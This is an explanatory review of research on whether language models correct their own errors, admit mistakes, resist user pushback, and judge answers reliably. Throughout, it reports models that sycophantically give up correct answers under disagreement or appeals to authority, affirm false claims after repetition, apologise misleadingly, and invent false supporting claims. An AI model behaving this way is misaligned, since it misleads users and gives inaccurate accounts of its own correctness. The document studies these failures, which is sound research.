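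*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports a similar improvement in smaller models. Training them to verify their own solutions made them much more accurate at this, and also good at checking another model's solutions.

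## Does a model correct an error less often in its own words than in someone else's?

A model that answers without reasoning first corrects its own errors less often than someone else's. In the main test, 14 such models corrected an error in their own reply 64.5% less often, on average, than the same error in a user's message. Reasoning models show little of this difference. It is less clear how much this matters in ordinary use, because most of the errors in that test were planted. Nobody asks the models in these experiments to check anything, so they have to notice the error while they write.

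### Building on an early mistake

GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not a prime number and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. In fact, 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9677. Zhang, Press and colleagues argue in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) that the model produced the false multiplication to stay consistent with its first word, "No".

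In one study, ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered 1,500 yes/no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. When that answer was wrong, the researchers picked out the false claim supporting it and asked the same model about the claim in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

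Telling the models to think step by step made them much more accurate. But in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning contained a claim it would reject if asked about that claim separately.

These results show that a model can write something it would reject elsewhere, but they don't show why. The question in the new session was simpler than the original and came without the earlier wrong answer. A test can show whether it matters whose error it is only if everything else stays the same.

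### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) comes close to testing this. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui writes "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. In Tsui's example, the model explains to the user that 1 + 1 is 2, but when the 3 is in its own reply, it stops there without correcting it.

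The test has three sets of problems. The percentages are averages over 14 open models, and an error counts as corrected if the model then reaches the right answer.

| Test set | Problems | Type of error | Corrected in the user's message | Corrected in the model's own turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | Wrong answers to trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A | 91.0% | 49.9% |
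| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | Mistakes that GPT-4.1 inserted into solutions to school mathematics problems | 88.1% | 18.3% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | Mistakes that a language model really made on harder mathematics problems | 62.0% | 20.0% |

One PRM800K-SC problem is to count the ways to seat five Democrats, five Republicans and one independent around a circular table, with each party sitting together. The faulty solution correctly finds two ways to arrange the three groups, but then counts 5!/2 = 60 orders within each party instead of 5! = 120. It gets 2 × 60 × 60 = 7,200, when the correct answer is 2 × 120 × 120 = 28,800.

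Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own turn / share corrected in the user's message).

If a model corrects 85% of the errors in users' messages and 30% of the same errors in its own turn, its blind spot is 1 − 0.30/0.85, or about 65%. A blind spot of zero means that the model corrects errors at the same rate in both places, whether that rate is high or low.

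Individual models varied widely around the 64.5% average. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched off, corrected 0.4%. Four of the models also had an average blind spot of 62.8% on logic and object-tracking problems, so the effect isn't limited to mathematics.

Few companies let users write the beginning of a closed model's reply, but Tsui was able to do this with two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4%. Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own turn, so the difficulty of the errors can't explain the gap.

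The two versions differ in more than the apparent author. The model has to respond to a user's message, so it must write something about the error, but it can end its own reply once that reply contains an answer. Tsui acknowledges that the test can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from the effect of the position in the conversation.

This may explain why Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, didn't find the same asymmetry. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a wrong solution, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own answer in earlier turns, and then asked for a new answer. On 43 problems about shapes, accuracy fell by an average of 39% with the user's error and 37% with the model's. On programming problems, it fell by 45% with the user's error and 36% with the model's, even though the model's error appeared five times and the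 user's only once.

In this experiment the model starts a new reply in both cases, and the user says they believe the wrong answer, which encourages sycophancy. A model therefore isn't always more likely to accept its own words than a user's. The blind spot appears when the model is partway through a reply that already contains the error.

### Errors that models really make

The main objection to the 64.5% figure is that the models didn't make the errors. A model that would never write "1 + 1 is 3" may behave oddly when that error appears in its reply, so a test full of such errors can't measure how often models fail to correct themselves in practice.

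Tsui also tested errors that three small models had made themselves and left uncorrected, so the correction rate in the models' own turn was zero by definition. When Tsui presented these errors as a user's, the models corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test.

That is far less than the planted errors would suggest, but Tsui argues that it is only a lower bound. When a model also fails to correct the user's version, it may be unable to find the right answer, and then the test can't show whether it would have missed the error in its own turn anyway. Planted errors avoid this problem because a model can usually fix them in a user's message. They are therefore useful for studying the cause of the blind spot, but 64.5% should not be treated as an estimate of its size in ordinary use. Even the lower bound may be slightly too high, since a model that tries a problem again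 will sometimes get it right without detecting the error.

### Answers that a model could have retracted

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied natural errors without this uncertainty by using only wrong answers that a model had produced itself and could recognise as wrong when questioned separately.

For example, a model answers "Hillary Clinton" when asked for a politician born in New York City. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model where Clinton was born. If it names another city, it has the knowledge to reject its own answer. They then put the answer back into the model's turn and let it continue, to see whether it takes the answer back. These are the shares of wrong answers that three models retracted:

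| Model | People with a given profession and birthplace | Celebrities with a given parent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

The retractions were rare but mostly justified. Between 77% and 99% of the answers that the models took back were wrong.

Often a model failed to retract an answer because it stopped writing after giving it. On the birthplace questions, Llama ended its sentence right after the name in 74% of cases. When the researchers added the word "is" after the name, so that the sentence had to continue, Llama's retraction rate rose from 26% to 57%. But the extra word made no difference on the celebrity questions, so stopping early can't be the whole explanation.

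### Internal belief

A model that doesn't retract a wrong answer might internally represent the answer as correct, or represent it as wrong without saying so. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They trained it on 2,400 right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions, none of which involved retractions. They then applied the probe to the activations just after a model's own answer and called its score the model's "belief" that the answer was correct.

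The probe was poor at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers they would retract. This suggests that the models usually failed to retract a wrong answer because their activations resembled those that follow a correct one. This isn't surprising, even though the same models could reject the answers separately. The models had chosen to give these wrong answers, so something in the original question must have made them seem right.

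Yang and Jia also changed this internal state directly, to test whether it causes the retraction or is only correlated with it. They subtracted the average activations after wrong answers from those after right answers, which gives a direction from "wrong" to "right". Moving the activations towards "wrong" at the last token of an answer made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, and moving them towards "right" reduced retractions to nearly zero.

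This is good evidence that the state influences retraction, but steering alone isn't a remedy. When the researchers pushed Llama towards "wrong" and also added "is", it retracted 97% of its wrong birthplace answers, but only half of its retractions were justified. Half of the answers were wrong, so Llama was retracting almost every answer, including the correct ones. Steering becomes useful if a separate probe first picks out the answers that are probably wrong. With the probe, Llama retracted 74% of its wrong answers, and 81% of its retractions were justified.

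Ordinary fine-tuning worked at least as well. Yang and Jia trained Llama to say after each answer whether it was correct. Llama then retracted 85% of its wrong answers on the birthplace questions and 90% on the celebrity questions. The original probe also separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately after the training, which suggests that the training changed more than the wording of the replies.

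### Training examples without corrections

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that models learn from. People who write sample answers for training usually leave out their false starts. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "however" and "hmm", in eight training datasets. In five widely used collections of ordinary answers, the typical example contained none of these words, and at least 95% of examples contained no more than one. In two large collections of text by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one collection and 170 in the other.

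A model trained on polished answers has seen many replies to other people's mistakes but hardly any replies that correct themselves partway through. If this is the cause, training on examples with corrections should reduce the blind spot. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples written by a reasoning model:

| Test set | Own errors corrected, before | Own errors corrected, after | User's errors corrected, before | User's errors corrected, after |
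|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 13.6% | 61.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1.9% | 36.3% | 65.2% | 55.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 2.0% | 23.2% | 18.1% | 29.5% |

The average blind spot fell by 76%, although more than 98% of the training examples had nothing to do with mathematics. The model must therefore have learned a general habit rather than the solutions. Part of the reduction on the first two test sets came from the model becoming worse at correcting users. On SCLI5 the blind spot fell from 83% to 9%, but it would have fallen only to 22% if the model had stayed as good at correcting users.

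These tests again use planted errors, and a model that learns to fix those may still miss its own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They planted errors in a fifth of the training solutions and followed each one with a statement that it was a mistake, then the correct step.

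The models learned to recognise planted errors well, but they usually missed natural errors made by a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. The planted multiplication errors included at least 95% of the exact mistakes that the models made, so the type of error wasn't the problem.

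A model probably corrects natural errors less often because they occur where it tends to make them, so the wrong result is still the most probable one when it returns to the step. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40%. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time.

This also suggests why reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer, may teach self-correction better. The model trains on its own mistakes, where it tends to make them. However, Nam and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with errors planted in the prompt made small models much better at ignoring such errors, but not reliably better at improving their own answers over several attempts.

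### "Wait"

Without any training, Tsui reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%, by adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn. On GSM8K-SC, this raised the share of errors that models corrected in their own turn from 18.3% to 79.6%. Adding "But" or "However" instead raised the rate to about 61% and 60%, respectively.

The models could evidently already correct most of these errors, and needed only the word "Wait", which usually comes before a correction. But every answer in the test is wrong, so the test doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct one.

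### Whose turn it is

Tsui also compared the activations inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B across the two versions of the test. The error's text is the same in both versions, but the activations at its last token differ because the model also processes a marker showing whose turn it is. Tsui subtracts the average activations for the user's turn from those for the model's turn and calls the result the conversational-role direction.

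To test whether this direction affects correction, Tsui shifted the activations towards "user's turn" while leaving the error in the model's own turn. On GSM8K-SC, this raised the share of errors corrected from 1.9% to up to 31.4% for Llama, and from 19.0% to 60.8% for Qwen. Shifts of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect. The direction came from GSM8K-SC, but shifting along it also increased Llama's corrections on the two other test sets.

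So a model's internal record of whose turn it is affects whether it corrects an error. This explains only part of the gap, because even with the largest shift, both models corrected well below the 65.2% and 89.5% of errors that they corrected in a user's message. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

If the role is part of the problem, a model might correct more of its errors when its answer appears in a new session as someone else's text. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this for reviewing documents and code but does not measure the blind spot.

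### A mathematical account

In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, proposed a theory of why the blind spot occurs. They describe a model's internal state at step t as a list of numbers, h_t. The matrix

J_t = ∂h_t / ∂h_(t−1)

describes how a small change in one state alters the next. Multiplying these matrices for all the steps gives a matrix F, which describes how a change at the beginning affects the state at the end. The theory depends on F's spectral radius ρ, the absolute size of its largest eigenvalue. Roughly speaking, disturbances can keep growing if ρ is above 1, and they die out if it is below 1. In the simplest case, where each step multiplies a disturbance by 1.02, it is 2.7 times as large after 50 steps. With 0.98 it shrinks to about a third.

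Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. An error that keeps growing would make the wrong continuation seem at least as probable as the right one. The model could still correct an error that fades.

The theory predicts that models trained only on error-free examples have a ρ of at least 1, and that reinforcement learning brings it below 1. The paper's estimates fit this. Llama-3-8B has a ρ of 1.31 and a blind spot of 64.2%, and Qwen2.5-7B has a ρ of 1.22 and a blind spot of 61.5%. Of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B has a ρ of 0.81 and a blind spot of 9.8%, and QwQ-32B has a ρ of 0.74 and a blind spot of 7.4%. But the two pairs of models differ in many other ways, and DeepSeek trained the distilled model on another model's output rather than by reinforcement learning.

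The theory also predicts when a word such as "Wait" will work. Its effect on the internal state, on a scale from 0 to 1, has to exceed

(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

This part of the theory fails for models with a ρ of 1 or more, which are the models it predicts have a blind spot. For Llama-3-8B, with a ρ of 1.31, the threshold is −0.13, so any word should work. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold "vacuous" in such cases and say that the model first needs reinforcement learning, but Tsui found that "Wait" works on models of this kind without any training. Petrova and Vejsiu reproduce Tsui's result only by assuming a ρ of 0.95, at which their theory predicts no blind spot to remove. Their proof is also faulty, because they derive that the word's effect must be below the threshold and then conclude that it must be above it.

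A more basic problem is that the theory treats a user's error as text and the model's own error as a disturbance of its internal state. In Tsui's test, the model reads both errors as text, so the theory doesn't explain why the model should treat them differently.

Petrova and Vejsiu also say that their theory accounts for the error depth hypothesis, because it predicts that errors in the middle of a text are the easiest to correct. But *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* uses "deeper" to describe the errors of stronger models, which are harder to fix, and depth in this sense needn't depend on where an error occurs. The estimates of ρ may still be useful for predicting which models correct themselves, but the theory doesn't yet explain the blind spot.

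### Reasoning models

For planted errors, reasoning removes most of the blind spot. Tsui tested several Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched on and off, and compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1, the reasoning model built on the same base. These are the shares of errors that the models corrected in their own turn, averaged over the three test sets:

| Model | No reasoning | No reasoning, with "Wait" | With reasoning |
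|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

The same Qwen3 model has a large blind spot in one mode and little or none in the other, so learning from examples with corrections is not enough. The model also has to be in a mode where it uses what it learned. Such training also doesn't always remove the blind spot, as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B still had one of 49% on the trivial questions.

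Reasoning can also stop models from making new mistakes after old ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced some of the model's earlier totals with wrong ones, then checked its addition in turn 100. An addition counted as correct even if it started from a wrong total, so the old errors didn't automatically cause new ones.

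Without reasoning, models made more mistakes when their history contained more errors. This included very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect when the history was correct. Qwen3 models with reasoning were just as accurate when every total in their history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the pattern. The reasoning models also worked out each new turn without referring to their earlier answers. Models without reasoning did better when the history was removed.

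These results don't show that reasoning models find their own natural errors. Yang and Jia left such models out of their study of retraction, and most of the checks that reasoning models write confirm the answer they already have. In tests by Nam and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering, was one of the models that became less accurate when their earlier turns contained mistakes.

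How often a reasoning model checks itself also depends on what else is in the prompt. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that two models solving competition mathematics problems checked their work less often when the prompt contained a long extra text. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to their reasoning recovered some of the lost accuracy, but it helped more when the researchers also removed the extra text.

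## Does a model admit its error after reading the correct answer?

Models often admit an error after reading the correct answer, but they also say they were wrong when they were right. An admission is therefore informative only if the same model rarely gives up a correct answer after reading a wrong one. In an October 2026 experiment, a model that could see its earlier reasoning corrected 23.3% of its wrong answers after reading a one-sentence note giving the correct answer, and gave up 1.9% of its correct answers after reading a one-sentence note giving a wrong one. When the note included an argument, the rates were 71.4% and 20.5%.

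### Recognition or sycophancy

Suppose a model answers that 20 integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10, and the user replies that there are 19. The model writes that the user is right and that it miscounted. It could write the same reply whether it counted again and found 19 or copied 19 from the user's message and added an explanation that fits.

A model can give the same kind of reply when its original answer was correct. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, give the example of a model that correctly names London as the capital of the UK. When the user says this is completely false, the model apologises and changes its answer to Edinburgh.

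In real cases, it can be harder to tell whether a model that admits an error actually made one. In December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 criticised its own first response to a US Department of Energy report on climate science. That response had treated the report as one viewpoint and relied on the scientific consensus, which Claude now called a basic flaw in how language models approach the subject. But scientists dispute the report. David Lobell of Stanford University told Carbon Brief that it discusses the direct benefits of CO2 for plants without addressing the net effect, which many studies have found to be negative. Claude's self-criticism reads like an admission of error, but its first response may have been better.

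To tell whether a model recognises its error or is just being sycophantic, we must also test how often it accepts wrong suggestions. A model that accepts 80% of corrections when it is wrong and 75% of wrong suggestions when it is right is mostly agreeing with whatever it was told last. A model with rates of 40% and 2% corrects half as many errors, but its concessions are much better evidence that it was wrong.

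Researchers also need to know how often the model would have changed its answer without being challenged. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tests eleven closed models and compares each challenged conversation with a replay that omits only the challenge.

### The replay experiment

Ni's experiment with Qwen3.5-27B tests correct suggestions, wrong suggestions, and a control with none. It uses MMLU-Pro questions reduced to four options each. Ni first put each question to the model seven times, varying the order of the options and whether the model could reason. The main results come from 100 questions that the model got right three to five of those times, because a suggestion is unlikely to change an answer the model always gets right. The model's long reasoning mode was off, but the prompt asked for a few sentences of explanation before the answer.

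Ni recorded the model's first answer, then asked the question again with a note saying that another participant had chosen a certain option. Incorrect notes named the wrong option that the model was most likely to choose. Some notes also included an argument by Claude Opus 5.5, written either to explain the correct answer or to make the wrong one as persuasive as possible.

Before the note, the model saw either no earlier answer, its own first reasoning and answer as its previous turn, or the same text as "another participant's worked solution". In the table, the notes are correct in the third column and wrong in the fourth:

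| Earlier answer in view | Note | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 21.4% | 5.2% |
| None | One sentence | 80.2% | 27.6% |
| None | With argument | 95.0% | 40.2% |
| The model's own | None | 8.5% | 2.1% |
| The model's own | One sentence | 23.3% | 1.9% |
| The model's own | With argument | 71.4% | 20.5% |
| Same text, as someone else's | None | 15.7% | 0.0% |
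| Same text, as someone else's | One sentence | 44.8% | 1.0% |
| Same text, as someone else's | With argument | 80.0% | 16.1% |

When the model could see its earlier answer, it gave up 1.9% of its correct answers after reading a one-sentence wrong note, about as many as with no note. But seeing its earlier answer also made it less likely to correct its mistakes. It fixed 23.3% of them after reading the correct note, compared with 8.5% when it was asked whether to keep or change its answer without a note.

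The results suggest that a model defends an answer at most in small part because the answer is its own. When the first answer was correct, the replayed text reduced the effect of a one-sentence wrong note by about 22 points, whether Ni presented that text as the model's own or as someone else's.

Ownership may matter more when the first answer is wrong, since the correct note fixed 44.8% of errors that Ni attributed to someone else. After subtracting the changes that happened without a note, the replay lowered the correction rate by 40 points when the text was the model's own and by 32 when it was someone else's. Most of the reduction therefore doesn't seem to depend on ownership. However, both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 15 to 64 points and 10 to 53 points. (The self-correction blind spot is a separate effect, since Ni's model always begins a new reply.)

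Replaying the reasoning along with the answer seems to help the model resist arguments. When Ni replayed only the final answer as the model's own, a wrong note with an argument changed 30.9% of correct answers, compared with 20.5% when the reasoning was included. The answer-only text was also shorter and formatted differently, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference. According to Ni, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* similarly found that a correct derivation helped a model keep a correct answer, while the result alone did not, and that a wrong derivation made a model less likely to accept a correction.

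### How much a concession tells the user

Suppose a user doesn't know whether the model or the note is right, but knows that one of them is. Let q be the probability that the note is right, before the model replies. Let c be the share of wrong answers the model gives up after a correct note, and h the share of correct answers it gives up after a wrong one. If the model concedes, the probability that the note is right is

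qc / [qc + (1 − q)h].

These are the results for Ni's model with its own earlier answer in view:

| | One-sentence note | Note with argument |
|---|---|---|
| c | 23.3% | 71.4% |
| h | 1.9% | 20.5% |
| c divided by h | 12.3 | 3.5 |
| Note is right after a concession, if q = 50% | 92% | 78% |
| Note is right after a concession, if q = 20% | 75% | 47% |

When given an argument, a model concedes three times as often if its answer is wrong, but nearly eleven times as often if its answer is right. A concession to an argument is therefore weaker evidence that the model was wrong. If one note in five is correct, a model that concedes to an argument is slightly more likely to have abandoned a correct answer than a wrong one.

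A model's refusal to concede is also evidence, in this case that it is right, and the evidence is stronger after an argument than after a one-sentence note. With q at 50%, a model that holds out against an argument is right 74% of the time. A model that holds out against a note is right only 56% of the time, because it would usually have held out even if it were wrong.

Arguments can still be worthwhile if the aim is a correct final answer. With q at 50%, the model's final answer is right in 61% of cases after a one-sentence note and 75% after a note with an argument. By the same calculation, arguments improve the final answers as long as more than about 28% of the notes are right. Below that, they cause more errors than they fix.

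These percentages apply to one model and one benchmark, and some of the rates are imprecise. In a related run with different wording, the model got 14.8% of the 100 questions wrong without advice. At that rate, only about 45 of the 300 trials (each question with three option orders) would begin with a wrong answer. The ratio of 12.3 is sensitive to small changes in h. If the true value of h were 4% instead of 1.9%, the ratio would be about 6.

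Some of the "wrong" notes may have been right, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted the answer key for only 79 of the 100 questions. On those 79, replaying the model's own correct answer reduced the effect of a one-sentence wrong note by 14.6 points instead of 22.3.

Other models may behave very differently. Ni cites a September 2026 study by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but less than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A concession from Gemini would probably be stronger evidence of a real error, if Gemini also accepts correct notes reasonably often.

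### Authority, confidence and position

Ni also tested the model on 300 questions that it had answered correctly all seven times, without showing it an earlier answer. With no note, it got 0.9% wrong. The error rate was 6.6% when another participant tentatively suggested a wrong option after the question, and 49.9% when the "session organiser" stated the same option as a fact.

Neither version contained any evidence about the question, so the difference came entirely from who made the claim and how confidently they made it. Replacing the organiser with a named professor of the subject had little effect.

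A note with only a one-sentence claim did the most harm just before the model answered, while a note that added a false argument did the most harm before the question. When the organiser's confident note included a false argument and came before the question, the model answered wrongly 90.0% of the time. In a conversation, a user normally disagrees after the question. False arguments did less harm there than before the question, but still more than one-sentence claims.

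Appeals to authority can also mislead commercial chatbots. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested them on diagnostic cases with misleading cues in the prompt. ChatGPT's accuracy was 57.5% without a cue, 43.5% with a misleading cue, and 28.5% with one that appealed to authority. Gemini's was 65.0%, 53.0% and 32.5% respectively. Because the cues came with the question, these results don't show how readily a model abandons an answer it has already given.

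### Disagreement without an argument

A user who only says "I don't think that's right" offers no new evidence. The model might still find a mistake by thinking again, but only if its answer was wrong.

In *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, UNESCO and University College London challenged correct answers by 15 models, moving from simple disagreement to claims of expertise and invented evidence. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), every model gave way, and some could be pushed into agreeing that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

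The study's best-known figure, eight in ten, is easy to misread. Global Issues reports that, of the answers that changed, about eight in ten changed at the first disagreement. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* instead says that models moved away from correct facts eight out of ten times when users mildly disagreed.

The share of all correct answers that changed at this point must be much lower. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* reports that accuracy started at around 90% and fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under repeated challenges. If no answers improved, then of every 90 correct answers, 31 to 35 eventually changed, and about 25 to 28, or roughly three in ten, changed at the first disagreement.

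Reversing three in ten answers is still a lot when the challenge offers no evidence. The rate was higher in an older study by Laban and colleagues, cited by Alnasser and colleagues, where models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the older one includes wrong answers too. The climate study challenged only correct answers, so it measures sycophancy but not how often the same models would correct a mistake.

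### Repeated disagreement and second chances

Researchers at the University of Arizona repeated 100 false statements to seven models, up to 50 times in the same conversation. The models date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the models affirmed the false statements in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies.

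GPT-3.5 had the highest rate. It accepted three of the 100 statements at first and 18 after 50 repetitions, according to Inc. Russia. Some models also switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement, so their final verdict can depend on when the user stops.

In a second test, the researchers used 33 increasingly forceful messages, from calm disagreement to insults. GPT-3.5 affirmed false statements in 2.6% of replies, compared with 12.3% under simple repetition. This is compatible with Ni's finding that arguments win more concessions, because Ni's arguments were explanations written for each question, and an insult gives a model no reason to think a claim is true. DeepSeek-R1's rate of affirming false statements rose from 1% to 22.2%, though Digital Trends notes that its frequent sarcasm made some replies hard to classify.

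The researchers then showed each model the replies in which it had affirmed a false statement and asked it to reconsider. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of their errors, Llama 3 70B corrected 96%, and GPT-3.5 corrected 32%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had made only four errors.

Every reply in the Arizona test was wrong, so the perfect scores don't show whether these models would also have taken back correct replies. The climate study has the opposite gap, but the two used different models and questions, so their results can't be combined to fill it.

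Newer models also abandon correct positions more often as a conversation continues. *SPINE* (2026) checks that a model's first reply is correct, then measures every five turns how often the model has abandoned its position under pressure. The rate rose with the number of turns for every model. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rates among the commercial models. Models that resisted better were also more likely to return to the correct position after partly giving in.

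*SPINE* covers both false factual assumptions and unethical requests. It attributes the difference between them to developers training models not to endorse stereotypes, with no equivalent training to defend a correct fact against a persistent user. If so, a model's resistance to one kind of pressure may not reliably predict its resistance to the other.

Repeated pressure doesn't always push a model towards the user's view. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), open models faced five turns of growing scepticism about climate science. A Llama model became less firm about established facts but firmer in correcting myths. A Mistral model, which had hardly reacted to a single sceptical message, began to assert the science more strongly. Neither change would have shown up in a test with only one challenge.

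### Apologies that change nothing

A model can also apologise without conceding anything. Alnasser and colleagues separated what a model does with its claim from how it treats the user, in 32,340 replies by 14 models. The models answered 210 questions that asked for facts, explanations or advice, and the researchers then challenged each answer. The challenges disputed one of six things:

- the truth of the claim
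- its evidence
- the model's competence
- its agreement with established knowledge
- the model's right to give advice
- the safety of the advice.

Each challenge came in three strengths. The first challenge ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false".

The models kept their original claim in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. Yet 85% of replies validated the user, for example with praise or agreement, and 32.7% contained an explicit apology.

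The models kept their claim in 58.7% of the replies with an apology, compared with 68.1% of those without one. In about 19% of all replies, a model apologised but kept its claim. Stronger challenges contained no more evidence than mild ones, but they drew more apologies (42.4%, compared with 22.5%).

About 96% of the first answers to the factual questions were correct. When a model apologised for a first answer and then repeated it, the answer was usually right and the apology was misleading. A user who reads only the first sentence of the reply may think the model has admitted an error, and a researcher who counts phrases such as "you're right" will make the same mistake. A test of concession therefore has to compare the answers before and after the challenge, as Ni's does.

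Models can also refer the user elsewhere instead of conceding or defending their answer. When users challenged health advice, 57.3% of replies deferred to an outside authority, such as a doctor, compared with 5.7% for factual questions across all subjects.

The 14 models differed greatly in how often they dropped their claims, and the differences did not match their general ability. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies and the small DeepSeek 7B in 40%, but Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size as DeepSeek 7B, did so in only 1.8%. When a challenge directly disputed a fact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 22.8 percentage points more often than its own average, while DeepSeek 7B kept its claim 25.0 points less often than its own.

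The labels for apologies are more reliable than those for claims. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the 14 models under study, assigned both. It agreed with a human expert almost perfectly about whether a reply contained an apology (κ = 0.94), but only moderately about what had happened to the claim (κ = 0.52). The main difficulty was telling a softened claim from an unchanged one. When the researchers grouped unchanged claims with softened ones, and dropped claims with replaced ones, κ rose to 0.67.

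## What makes a model's verdict more reliable?

The most effective methods give the judge something it lacks, such as a test result, a calculation or a correct reference answer. Reasoning before the verdict also helps a lot in mathematics and code, and showing the answers in both orders reveals verdicts that change with the order. Rubrics that the judge writes itself and panels of several judges help less, because models often lack the same knowledge and make the same mistakes. Statistical correction can give an accurate average over many answers, but it can't determine which of two answers is correct.

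### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that must answer at once has no room to check a calculation. Jayarao and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in small Qwen3 models and compared its effect with other aids. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over the four categories of RewardBench:

| What the judge gets | Accuracy | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 79.1% | 1.0 |
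| Three attempts, combined | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| A prepared list of criteria | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| A reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Reasoning added 19 points in the category that covers mathematics and code, but only one point on easy chat questions. On safety questions, the prepared criteria worked better than reasoning (95.3% against 87.7%), probably because they described a proper refusal. With reasoning, the judge also kept its verdict 91% of the time when the two answers were swapped, up from 83%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety questions even with reasoning, so a judge needs some ability to begin with.

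Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, seem to disagree, because they describe the benefit of deeper reasoning as minor. Their test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. One score counts the pairs where the verdict doesn't reverse when the answers swap places. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking. (A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking.)

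SAGE therefore measures consistency, not correctness. Feng and colleagues also compared low with high reasoning effort in one model, gpt-oss-120b, so the judge reasoned in every condition. Both findings can be true, because some reasoning makes a judge much more accurate than none, while further effort makes it only slightly more consistent. Further effort may still improve accuracy on hard tasks, since *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* found a large benefit for the same model.

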